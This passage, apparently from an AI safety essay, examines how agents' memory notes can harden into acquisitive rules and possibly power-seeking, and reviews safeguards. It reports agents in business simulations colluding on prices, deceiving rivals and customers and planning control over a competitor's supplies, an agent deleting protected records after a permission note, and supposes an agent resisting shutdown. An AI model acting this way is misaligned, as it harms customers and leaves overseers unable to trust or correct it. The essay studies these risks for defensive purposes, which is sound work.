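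About two-thirds of the change therefore survived. An operator who checked only the self-description would have seen the original text and missed that the agent no longer matched it.

It is less clear that the edited self-description caused what remained. The memories described users who wanted quick, confident answers, and an agent could follow those preferences even if nobody had edited its description. The experiment had no agents that kept the original description through the same training phase. If such agents had also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect of its own.

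Tallam also did not test agents with the description restored and the memories deleted. Those agents would have had the same input as the first group, and the weights stayed fixed, so the persistence must have come from the remaining text. The experiment used only one model and five tasks, and relied on another model's scores.

A second pilot, using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, replaced the judge with measures of how far each answer differed from the original agent's. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory, the measured difference in meaning was still about 80% of what it had been before.

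The memory in this pilot consisted of 50 general questions and answers about technology that Tallam had written in advance. It contained nothing about acting decisively, so it couldn't have preserved that habit, and the result isn't a replication. The short answers in the memory may have led the models to answer briefly too. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a leftover effect of memory from the effect of any change to the context. The first experiment is better evidence that correcting one file may fail, though the behavior that survived there may reflect users' wishes more than the agent's view of itself.

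### From notes into weights

The effects described so far disappear if an operator clears all the text, but a habit can persist if a developer trains the model on what its agents have produced, even without the note itself. Suppose the warehouse agent follows "Always rent early" for a hundred episodes, and the developer removes the note from the recorded prompts and trains the model on the rest. The training data then contains early leases with no instruction to explain them, so the model may learn to rent early by default. Reasoning traces could strengthen the effect if they contain the rule or arguments for it.

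In the toy model, this raises $b$. If training raised it from 0.05 to 0.20 and $g$ stayed at 0.5, the habit would settle at 0.40 instead of 0.10. Deleting the notes would then lower the habit only to 0.20 in the next episode.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow when models train on their own output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave small and medium-sized open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then generated training data for the next one. The researchers scored each trait from 1 to 100 and counted a run as amplifying if, at any point from the fourth cycle on, the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

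In most experiments, every cycle started again from the original model, so only the generated text passed from one cycle to the next. Traits usually held steady or faded. When the models trained on documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When they trained on answers to users, growth depended on tiny details. The belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. The researchers then took one of the runs in which it had grown and repeated it ten times, changing only the random choices in later cycles. The belief did not grow in any of the repeats.

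These results fit iterated learning fairly well. Each new model starts with the original model's ordinary tendencies, which act as its prior, and has to learn the added trait again by imitation. With larger samples, a trait of mystical enthusiasm lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Similarly, in iterated learning, a chain of learners moves more slowly towards the prior when each learner passes on more information.

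*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an earlier proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, if learning from context resembles Bayesian inference. That is consistent with the traits fading, because the researchers had added them to models with a different prior. A tendency to seek storage would be more likely to persist if the original model already leaned that way. In the 2026 paper's experiments with models trained on natural language, however, some features of the language did not change steadily in one direction.

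Roe and colleagues found reliable growth when they let each cycle continue from the previous cycle's weights and switched to direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so each cycle pushed the model further from the original. Some traits rose until they reached an extreme. When every cycle began again from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

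This matches the limits of the theory, since the learners no longer share one prior. It also resembles the way companies repeatedly update a model on the answers that users prefer. When imitation training amplified a habit, the models tended to become incoherent, and one answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. Models trained on preferences stayed more coherent, but their sentences became much shorter.

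The researchers tested each model on new questions without showing it the training examples, so the traits that persisted were in the weights. Shao and colleagues found the same kind of persistence in models that trained themselves on programming problems they had created. Two of these models became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, with no memory in the prompt. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

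So tendencies can outlast the text that produced them, but none of these models was trained on an agent's notes about its own habits. The experiment in which a model learned to reply in German from descriptions of the assistant Pangolin is closer to that case, but the researchers wrote the descriptions, and replying in German gave the model no advantage or disadvantage.

To test the warehouse agent, a developer would train two copies of one model, the first on episodes in which the agent had followed the note "Always rent early" and the second on episodes in which it had an irrelevant note of the same length. The developer would leave the notes out of both sets of training data. The experimenter would then run both copies with empty memories and a forecast that made early leases useless. If the first copy still signed more early leases than the second, the habit would have moved into its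 weights. Training further copies on the same episodes without the reasoning traces would show how much those traces had contributed.

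## Could a habit of acquiring particular things widen into an aim of gaining power?

Even if training moved the warehouse agent's habit into its weights, the agent would still only rent storage too early, which costs money but threatens nobody. AI safety researchers worry more about agents that seek power, because such agents might gain power over people. Repetition alone wouldn't turn a habit of renting storage into an aim of gaining power. The agent would have to start wanting a broader category of things that includes storage.

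### Why storage isn't power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money therefore gives people power, and physical restraint takes it away. Gaining a particular resource does not always increase power. If the warehouse agent spends all its cash on a ten-year lease, it gains storage but may lose power, since it can no longer pay for deliveries or move to a better site.

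Their formula measures how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's situation, and $R$ is a reward function, which sets how much each situation is worth under one goal. $\mathcal D$ is the range of goals under consideration, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent pursuing $R$ could collect from $s$ onwards. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

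Suppose an agent can move to any of $n$ places and stay there, and each place is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The agent's power is then the average value of the best place, which is $n/(n+1)$. Its power is 0.50 with one place, 0.67 with two, 0.90 with nine and 0.91 with ten, so a second place adds far more power than a tenth place does.

Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The proof relies on symmetry. For example, one site might have everything another has, plus a loading dock. Swapping the values of the matching parts turns any goal that favours the site without the dock into one that favours the site with it. Some other goals favour the second site because of the dock, so more goals favour that site overall.

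The theorem covers optimal policies, which pursue a given goal perfectly, and the researchers leave learned behavior to future work. It also treats power only as a means. An agent that wants to fill orders cheaply has a reason to keep some cash and space free, but only as much as the orders might require. The theorem therefore helps explain why agents with very different goals might all seek power, but not how a habit of renting storage could become a wish for power for its own sake.

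### Value systematization

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposes a process that could widen a habit of acquiring particular things into an aim of gaining power. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a child's desire to win games might become a desire for large-scale achievements. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

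Just as a new scientific theory has to fit the data, a new value has to preserve enough of the old ones. Ngo calls this requirement conservatism. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare, give simplicity far more weight than conservatism, so they have to accept some conclusions that most people reject.

Ngo separates intrinsic values from instrumental strategies, though he doubts that the line between them is sharp. He expects that early in training, AI systems will learn values closely connected to whatever earned them reward. Some of these would be welcome, such as obedience and honesty. Others might be values that people disapprove of but could reward by mistake, such as gaining access to more tools or stockpiling resources. An AI with values like these might systematize them into "gaining power over the world". Systematizing doesn't always lead towards power, since it could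 also merge human morality and coordination with other AIs into benevolence.

Ngo gives several reasons to expect simplification. Training favours simple solutions, and a network that has already mastered its training examples sometimes suddenly improves on new ones much later, apparently because it has found a simpler solution. Developers also encourage simplicity because it helps models apply what they know to new tasks. His last reason applies directly to agents that write. If developers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before a task, it may come to favour intentions that it can describe and justify quickly. For example, "expand our storage" is quicker to write than "rent before rents rise, unless the forecast is flat".

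Other forces work against broad values. Training changes a network's values slowly, and Ngo thinks early general-purpose AIs will need to simplify less than people do because they have more room and more data. He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values narrow. An AI that values acquiring resources, and then trains only in environments where money is the only resource, might come to value only money. Ngo acknowledges that the theory is very speculative, and he reports no experiment that tests it.

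### Does an agent need tidier values?

One commenter on Ngo's post asks why an agent that values three things for their own sake would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that summarizes them. The agent might use the summary as a shortcut when planning, but it would keep checking the shortcut against the original three.

Ngo answers that separate values leave many cases undecided. The warehouse agent might have notes to keep spare capacity and to keep costs low, which conflict whenever a bay stands idle. A broader value could settle the conflict, and he expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Another commenter asks why such a conflict needs fixing, since people constantly act on whichever consideration feels stronger at the moment. A preference for simplicity would also have to be stronger than the values it displaced, and the simplest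 set of values is an empty one. I think this is the weakest part of Ngo's case, because he has to assume the preference for simplicity that would cause values to broaden.

An agent that keeps notes may simplify them for the more mundane reason that its memory has limited room. If it has to shorten its file, it might combine entries about storage, racks and cash under the word "resources" without any wish for tidier values.

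Agents can also settle conflicts without simplifying their rules. A commenter distinguishes explicit systematization, in which someone works out a general procedure, from implicit systematization, in which repeated judgments gradually change the rules. Implicit systematization can make rules more complicated, as when chess experts learn more and more exceptions to their original principles. A warehouse agent that learned this way might replace its rule with a narrower one, such as "rent early if demand is rising and the lease ends by August".

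Even an explicit system of values may not control the person who states it. One commenter suspects that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with the rest of them. Another compares a written list of values to a map, which can be wrong about the territory. An agent's file could likewise contain "expand resources" while the agent goes on filling orders as before. But unlike a person, the agent receives the file as input before it acts. In the experiments on test repairs, agents acted on notes that misdescribed their situation.

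The most important disagreement for AI safety is whether AIs would want power for its own sake. A commenter points out that political movements seek power to achieve something else, and finds it more plausible that AIs would do the same. Ngo replies that an AI's final goals will probably be related to what training rewarded, which will likely include access to tools and stockpiles. The answer therefore depends on how often developers reward acquisition itself, rather than only the success it makes possible.

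### From one lease to "keep every option open"

Ngo's theory is mostly about training, so applying it to notes is an extrapolation. Suppose the warehouse agent, over several episodes, replaces "rented space before the rush" with "keep spare capacity", then with "expand resources", and finally with "keep every option open". Under each rule, the agent should acquire or keep some object $O$ when a condition $C$ holds. When the agent rewrites a rule, it can widen $C$, $O$ or both.

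| Rewrite | Condition lost | Change of object |
|---|---|---|
| "Rented space before the rush" to "keep spare capacity" | A rush is coming | Hardly any, since both concern storage |
| "Keep spare capacity" to "expand resources" | The limit implied by "spare" | From storage to anything useful |
| "Expand resources" to "keep every option open" | None | From things the agent has to things it could do |

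Only the loss of conditions has close experimental support, from the agents that turned a remark about one task into a standing rule. Those agents applied their notes to new subjects but kept repeating much the same act. Models trained on insecure code became harmful more generally, which looks more like a change of object. But that change arose in the weights rather than in written notes, and the character account explains it without assuming that the models summarized their values.

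One good lease would also not be enough to change what the agent aims for. By Ngo's definition of systematization, the agent must already have several values that it can treat as special cases of a broader one. If its file recorded that extra bays, spare racks and a cash reserve had each been useful, "expand resources" would be a natural summary. The commenter who considers such summaries mere shortcuts explains how they could replace the original values. A person who likes Alice and Bob may plan in terms of liking people, then gradually forget that this began as a convenience. An ideal agent would remember, but an agent that has lost its context would know only what its notes preserve. Ngo grants that forgotten shortcuts could look like systematization, but notes that they could also be narrower and more complicated than the original values.

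The last rewrite widens the rule and also changes which actions it favors. "Expand resources" gives the agent a reason to sign the ten-year lease, while "keep every option open" gives it a reason not to, because the lease ties up its cash. An agent with both notes would face a new conflict. "Keep every option open" is also close to the formal definition of seeking power, although it sounds like ordinary business caution. An agent that took it literally would have a reason to resist being shut down, because shutdown would close every option at once.

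An experimenter could measure the two kinds of widening separately by offering the agent useless storage in a quiet season and useless computing time before a rush. If the agent took the storage, that would show it had dropped the condition. If it took the computing time, that would suggest its object had changed, provided that an agent with an irrelevant note turned down the same offer.

### Beliefs that change what a goal requires

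New beliefs can also change how an agent pursues its stated goals, even when those goals stay the same. Seth Herd (2025) argues this in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, and compares it to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. If an AI concluded that some animals or other AIs count as people, it would apply its commitment to being helpful and harmless very differently. The warehouse agent might record that its operator judges managers by how much floor space they control. It would then have a reason to seek more space while still trying to please its operator.

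Herd distinguishes such shifts from "value crystallization", in which an agent reflects on its values and beliefs until they become coherent and stable. He thinks the result could be good or bad and would be hard to predict. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, but he noted that researchers could already test the idea with the limited memory systems available. Agents have since gained memory files that they manage themselves, and the experiments on overbroad notes have tested part of his claim by showing that remembered lessons change how agents behave. Those experiments did not let agents reflect on their values over many episodes, so they don't show whether an agent's values would crystallize or which values it would settle on.

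The same memory can help keep a habit instrumental. Agents discard strategies, in Ngo's sense, when they stop being useful, but an agent can only notice that a strategy has stopped being useful if it knows what the strategy was for. Suppose the note reads "rented in March because rents were about to rise; this cut the cost of filling orders". In the autumn the agent can check rents and see that the reason no longer holds. The operator can also correct the reason if it was false.

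Agents complied no better with rules that came with a reason, and this earlier finding is weak evidence that reasons help an agent reconsider. But a vague reason could make an agent less likely to reconsider. "Rented early because extra space gives us flexibility" would justify almost any acquisition, and flexibility is close to what the formula for power measures. A reason can keep the habit tied to its purpose only if it names something that can turn out to be false.

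### Agents that run a business

Business simulations come closer to acquisitive habits than the experiments on confirmation and test repair, because their agents gather money and stock over months of simulated time. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a vending machine with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. Each agent had to email suppliers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. In most experiments it saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it also had a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

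Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its most successful run, it built up more and more stock in storage and kept less cash. When the machine ran low, the agent ordered new products even though it already had some in storage. Backlund and Petersson consider this a sign of mismanagement, although it looks like hoarding. Their score also counted unsold goods at their purchase price, so a $117 order of drinks did not change the agent's net worth once the drinks arrived.

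Agents still manage stock badly in some newer simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) gives them a network of machines in which every restock requires a paid visit, and goods in the shared warehouse can't be sold until they reach a shelf. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based inventory system. An agent that overstocks in such a setting may just be bad at managing stock.

The agents in the original Vending-Bench were more likely to stop doing business than to pursue it obsessively. On average, every model tested stopped selling before its runs ended. OpenAI's o3-mini, the second-best model, spent long periods waiting for the next day, and its net worth fell as it kept paying the fee.

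Later agents were much more aggressive. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a new version that lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Its system prompt includes an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the agent's bank balance. In a related version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. According to Inc., Andon Labs, which created these simulations, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, deceived other players and lied to customers about refunds. Futurism reports that the agent also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

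Claude Fable 5 came closer to seeking power. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the agent's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The company calls this power-seeking. In some of the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Control over a rival's supplies would have given the agent more ways to get what it wanted, so the plan fits the formal definition of power-seeking. But the agent introduced the plan as "an opportunity to profit", and its operator had asked it to make a profit.

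Claude Opus 5 seems to have treated agreements as a means too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, but broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could break US competition law, but it later moved towards similar coordination. The model didn't always win by behaving this way. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five solo runs, the highest score at the time, but in an Arena round in July 2026 it made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechFeed.

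### Why making money on request reveals so little

Let $A$ be the observation that an agent pursues money hard. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it wants money for its own sake, as opposed to wanting it because of its instructions:

$$\frac{P(\text{intrinsic}\mid A)}{P(\text{instructed}\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid\text{intrinsic})}{P(A\mid\text{instructed})}\times\frac{P(\text{intrinsic})}{P(\text{instructed})}$$

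When the operator has ordered the agent to maximize its balance, both explanations predict $A$. If the two explanations gave $A$ invented probabilities of 95% and 90%, observing $A$ would raise the odds of the first over the second by only about 6%. If money were worthless to the task and the probabilities were 80% and 10%, the same observation would multiply those odds by eight. So these simulations can show that an agent can acquire money and what it will do to get it, but they are poorly suited to detecting an intrinsic goal. An operator would learn more by setting a target balance and telling the agent that anything above it has no value, which is the test of removing the reason for acquiring.

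The agents' methods are still a problem, because an operator who asks for profit may not want a cartel. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. At the time, it found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI seeks power to serve goals that conflict with people's. Fable 5's plan involves seeking power, but it looks more like specification gaming than the pursuit of the agent's own goal. Even that is uncertain, because an agent might reasonably read the phrase "whatever it takes" as permission.

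It would help to know whether these agents wrote down their habits and then followed the record. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of its sales, its stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved them. The latest ones would still have been in its recent history, so they could have influenced it for a while, but they couldn't have carried a habit across the whole run. When Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office, it used its notes for things like balances and projected cash flow, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Whatever those notes contained, its operators had instructed it to make a profit but not to place orders much larger than it could store, as Willison's *Project Vend* shows.

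Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that kept and defended a high price that reduced its income. Opus 4.8 spent time on strategy notes, often left its vending machine mostly empty, and charged far more for a Coke than its competitors. It refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, and referred to "premium positioning" in its reasoning. The phrase may have helped keep the price high, or the agent may have produced it to justify a price it would have charged anyway.

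## How can a record be kept from becoming a rule?

Opus 4.8's operator could have intervened at several points between the agent writing a phrase like "premium positioning" and acting on it again, whether or not that phrase kept its prices high. Safeguards exist or have been proposed for each point. The hardest case is an acquisitive rule that also improves the agent's score, because many safeguards use the score to decide what to keep.

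### Writing entries that keep their conditions

Liang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models to write notes that record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, instead of turning a single request into a standing rule. Suppose the warehouse agent's file contains "Always rent early. Extra space pays off." The same lease could have produced this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Leased 20 bays in March, five weeks before orders needed them. Rents rose in April. |
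| Reason | The March lease cost less than an April lease would have. |
| Scope | Months when the forecast shows rents rising and orders will fill the bays. |
| Expiry | Review after the next run, or sooner if rents fall. |
| Source | One lease in the agent's own log. The operator has approved no rule. |

This entry contains no instructions. If the operator wants a rule, it can go in a separate file with its conditions and the name of the person who approved it.

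Recording the occasion for a rule is not enough, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. After deleting a scheduled job, Opus 4.7 wrote a note against asking for confirmation of irreversible actions. The note named the job and quoted the user as saying "you don't need to confirm with me on this", so a later reader could see that the permission covered one job. But in a simulated storage task, the agent with this note skipped an optional check in all ten runs and deleted eleven years of correspondence that had to be preserved for an ongoing case. Without the note, it never did so. The researchers selected this example, but it suggests that an agent may follow a note's command and ignore the evidence beside it.

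Fuller entries take up more of a limited memory, and the agent has to work out each time what an old observation implies. Even so, the agent may lose little useful learning. In the experiments with ten rounds of practice, agents that kept factual records and discarded their guidance after each task did better than agents that stored their guidance.

The form alone can't stop an acquisitive rule, because the agent fills it in. The agent could enter "all seasons" under scope, "flexibility" under reason, and its good scores as the observation.

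### Testing a lesson before storing it

An operator can also make a lesson pass a test before it enters memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it.

After an episode, a language model proposes up to three lessons. Each must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect this should have, and which automatic check can measure the result. For example, one lesson applies when a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives both dates. It tells the agent to select round-trip mode and fill in both dates before searching, and the booking database shows whether this worked.

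The software then adds the lesson to a temporary copy of the agent's memory and assembles three sets of test tasks, called probes. By default, there are eight target probes ($T$), sixteen falsification probes ($F$) and sixteen regression probes ($R$). Target probes are new tasks where the lesson should help. Falsification probes test for cases where it does harm, and include tasks near the edge of the lesson's stated scope and decoys that resemble the original task but need different behavior. Regression probes are tasks the agent could already do.

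For a lesson $\ell$, let $\Delta_\ell(x)$ be the agent's score on probe $x$ with the lesson minus its score without it. Scores run from 0 to 1. The system stores the lesson only if all three of these conditions hold:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\Delta_\ell(x)\ge 0.03,\qquad \frac{\text{failures in }F}{|F|}\le 0.05,\qquad \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\max(0,-\Delta_\ell(x))\le 0.01$$

The first condition requires an average gain of at least three percentage points on the target probes. A falsification probe counts as a failure if the score drops or the predicted effect doesn't occur. The last condition limits the average loss on old tasks, and gains on some tasks don't offset losses on others.

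If a lesson helps but fails too many falsification probes, the system checks whether a narrower scope would exclude the failures. One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores on its target probes by 10.4 points but failed three of 16 falsification probes, because it also applied to requests to cancel an event or create a second one. The system narrowed it to cases where exactly one event matches and the user wants to change its time. The new version failed none of its probes and kept 73% of the gain. The system allows one revision and rejects lessons that still fail.

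It rejected a lesson to act directly on urgent instructions in a tool's output. The lesson helped on several target probes but failed five of 16 falsification probes, some of which contained planted instructions. No narrower scope separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

After storing a lesson, the software keeps checking whether it has the promised effect, and stops retrieving it if it fails too often.

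In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the test of usefulness but failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes. A system that tested only for improvement would have stored those 101 too. Tang and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time. The table shows the results on WebArena, the set of website tasks, and the share of stored lessons that later lowered scores on new tests.

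| Version | WebArena success | Harmful stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| No falsification probes | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| Free-form lessons with no stated scope or expected effect | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| A language model's judgment in place of automatic checks | 36.7% | 9.4% |

These results support writing the scope down as well as testing it, since free-form lessons did worst on both measures. They also suggest testing doesn't have to reduce useful learning, because the full system had the highest success rate. A stricter version stored few harmful lessons but improved the agent much less. The system can't test a lesson unless software can score the result, so it would exclude advice on, for example, calming an angry supplier. The best settings typically needed 20 to 40 automatic checks for each proposed lesson.

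The figures come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all much weaker than current models. The default settings use 16 falsification probes and a 5% failure limit, so a lesson that fails even one probe (6.25%) shouldn't be stored. But the lessons stored in that one run had failed 1.28% of their probes on average, so the run can't have followed those settings exactly.

Sixteen probes are also few. A lesson that fails none of them could still have a true failure rate of about 17%, because $0.83^{16}\approx0.05$. By the same calculation, we would need 59 probes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the test that accounts for this uncertainty, but the guarantee covers only situations like those the probes came from.

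In the warehouse example, the system would probably catch "Always rent early". The rule would do well on probes where rents are about to rise and badly on those where demand is flat, so the system would limit it to cases where rents are about to rise. "Hold as much space as we can afford" would be harder to catch. If the automatic check counts only orders delivered on time, extra space may help a little on some probes and hurt on none. The rule would then pass all three conditions, and the system would certify it even though it leads the agent to hoard space.

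Charging the agent for idle space would help if the charge outweighed the benefit of having it. The operator could also reject any lesson that leaves the agent with more than a set number of idle bays, regardless of how it affects the score. Tang and colleagues did something similar in their security tests, rejecting lessons that improved performance on tasks but made attacks more likely to succeed. They did not test any limit on acquiring resources.

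### Managing what is already stored

A rule that was sound when the agent stored it can become outdated, and rewriting it can remove its conditions. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM to deal with such changes. It would separate the process that updates memory from the agent's ordinary work and check each update before it becomes permanent. The risks they list include "procedural drift", in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working.

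SSGM combines consistency checks, control over who can read or change entries, and gradual forgetting. Lam and colleagues call it a "conceptual governance architecture" and support it with formal analysis, so it is best read as a proposal. Some of its components come from systems that other researchers have tested. For example, they cite Alqithami (2025), in which limiting memory reduced the computing required while agents' accounts of events stayed coherent. This supports forgetting as a technique, but it doesn't show that the whole framework would prevent a habit from becoming a rule.

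The forgetting formula shows a difficulty with habits. It gives each entry a relevance of

$$w(\tau)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\tau}{a}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry successfully, $a$ sets how quickly relevance fades, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. The software deletes or archives the entry when $w$ falls below a cutoff. Suppose the warehouse operator measures time in episodes and chooses $a=4$, $\kappa=1$ and a cutoff of 0.2. An entry that the agent stops using falls to 0.17 after seven episodes and disappears. But if the agent retrieves "Always rent early" in every episode, $\tau$ never exceeds 1 and the relevance never falls below 0.78. The formula forgets what the agent doesn't use, and a habit is something it uses all the time.

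The operator could instead measure the time since a check from outside the agent last confirmed the entry, for example by comparing the lease price with later rents. A bad rule would then expire even if the agent kept following it. But the agent could also lose useful lessons that rarely come up, such as how to prepare for a yearly peak. A rule that kept improving the agent's score would still stay in the record if the operator accepted the score as confirmation.

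Consistency checks have a similar limit. A log full of successful early leases doesn't contradict "Always rent early", so the check would need to compare the rule with something independent, such as an instruction from the operator to hold no idle space after August. It could be more useful for the operator to control changes by letting the agent add observations freely but requiring a person to approve any rule about acquiring space, money or access. That would catch a profitable acquisitive rule if the reviewer recognized it, though every approval would delay learning.

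### Supervising agents that retrain themselves

Deleting notes no longer removes a habit once training has moved it into the weights, so a safeguard also has to act during training. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an outside supervisor to two existing systems in which models train themselves. A model invents problems and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and training rewards success.

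The supervisor is a separate language model that can review the invented problem, the plan, the reasoning, the answer and the result of the program's check. It is allowed to point out errors and risks but not to give the right answer. The software summarizes the supervisor's comments on each batch of problems, and a language model merges the summary into the system prompt for the next training step.

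Shi and colleagues trained six models and tested, among other things, how well they resisted memory-induced reward hacking. The test comes from Shao and colleagues and uses cases that tempt a model to repeat highly rated actions, such as refunds, where they don't serve the user. The table shows how often each model resisted. With the fixed prompt, the models had written guidance during training but no feedback from a supervisor.

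| Starting model | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With fixed prompt | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

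Self-training made five of the six models less resistant, and the supervisor recovered some or all of the loss in each. The gains were large for the two Qwen3 models. Others were small. The test has only about 40 cases, so a gain of 4.8 points is a difference of two cases. Three of the supervised models still resisted less often than before self-training.

The supervisor only slightly reduced the models' ordinary abilities. Compared with self-training alone, the largest drop in a model's average score was 1.8 points in mathematics and 0.9 points in coding, and several averages rose. The supervisor gave feedback at every step in these runs, but Shi and colleagues report that less frequent reviews worked nearly as well.

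The supervisor reads plans and reasoning, so it could in principle object to a plan to hoard space even if the plan scored well. But Shi and colleagues found that its most effective feedback was on the results of the program's check. This feedback consists of statistics on how many solutions passed, which would look good if hoarding helped solutions pass. The supervisor's comments are also rewritten repeatedly as they are merged into the prompt, which is how other lessons lost their conditions. A warning against "renting space that no order needs" could become a general warning against renting, or vanish.

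None of these models managed a store of notes or had a chance to acquire anything. The results show that outside feedback during training can make a model less likely to misuse a record of past success. No one has tested whether such feedback would stop training from turning a note about acquiring things into a lasting tendency.

### Giving notes less authority when the agent reads them

An agent that reads an overbroad rule can still decide not to follow it. Liang and colleagues suggest training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high, but they did not test this. When Shao and colleagues told an agent to treat its memories as references, it regained only a little over a quarter of the refusals it had lost, so an instruction alone seems too weak. Stronger training might work better, but a model that doubted all its notes would also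 make less use of the good ones.

Developers already state how much notes should count. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude treats its memory files as context. Such statements describe the status of notes in the system, but they aren't evidence that a model will give notes only the weight they deserve. Liang and colleagues' system prompt also included a norm of caution, but Sonnet 4.6 usually broke that norm once it had a permission note.

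The way the software delivered the notes may have contributed. It put each note in a user message before the task, under a heading that called it the agent's memory. A model trained to obey users might therefore have treated its own notes somewhat like a user's instructions. Researchers could test this by delivering the same note as the output of a tool, labeled as written by the agent and not approved by any user. If agents then took fewer unsafe actions, developers would have an easy way to reduce the influence of bad notes, although useful notes might lose influence too.

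Liang and colleagues also suggest that the software around the agent store each memory with its scope, and ask the user before a remembered preference can justify an irreversible action. This wouldn't rely on the model's judgment, but it would bring back some of the interruptions that users in their experiments had complained about. The researchers add that developers should judge any safeguard by how agents behave, since even notes that looked narrow led to unsafe actions.

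In the warehouse, this rule would send a ten-year lease to the operator for approval, even if the agent had good reason to expect the lease to raise its score. But the agent could also rent one bay a month on cancellable terms, and no single step would be irreversible. To catch that, the software would have to count the bays and refuse new leases once the agent held, say, ten idle ones. This limit would work regardless of what the notes contain or how much hoarding raises the score. The agent would miss some worthwhile leases, at least until the operator raised the limit. The limit would also cover only the resources the operator had thought to count, so an agent following the note "expand resources" could still start collecting computing time.
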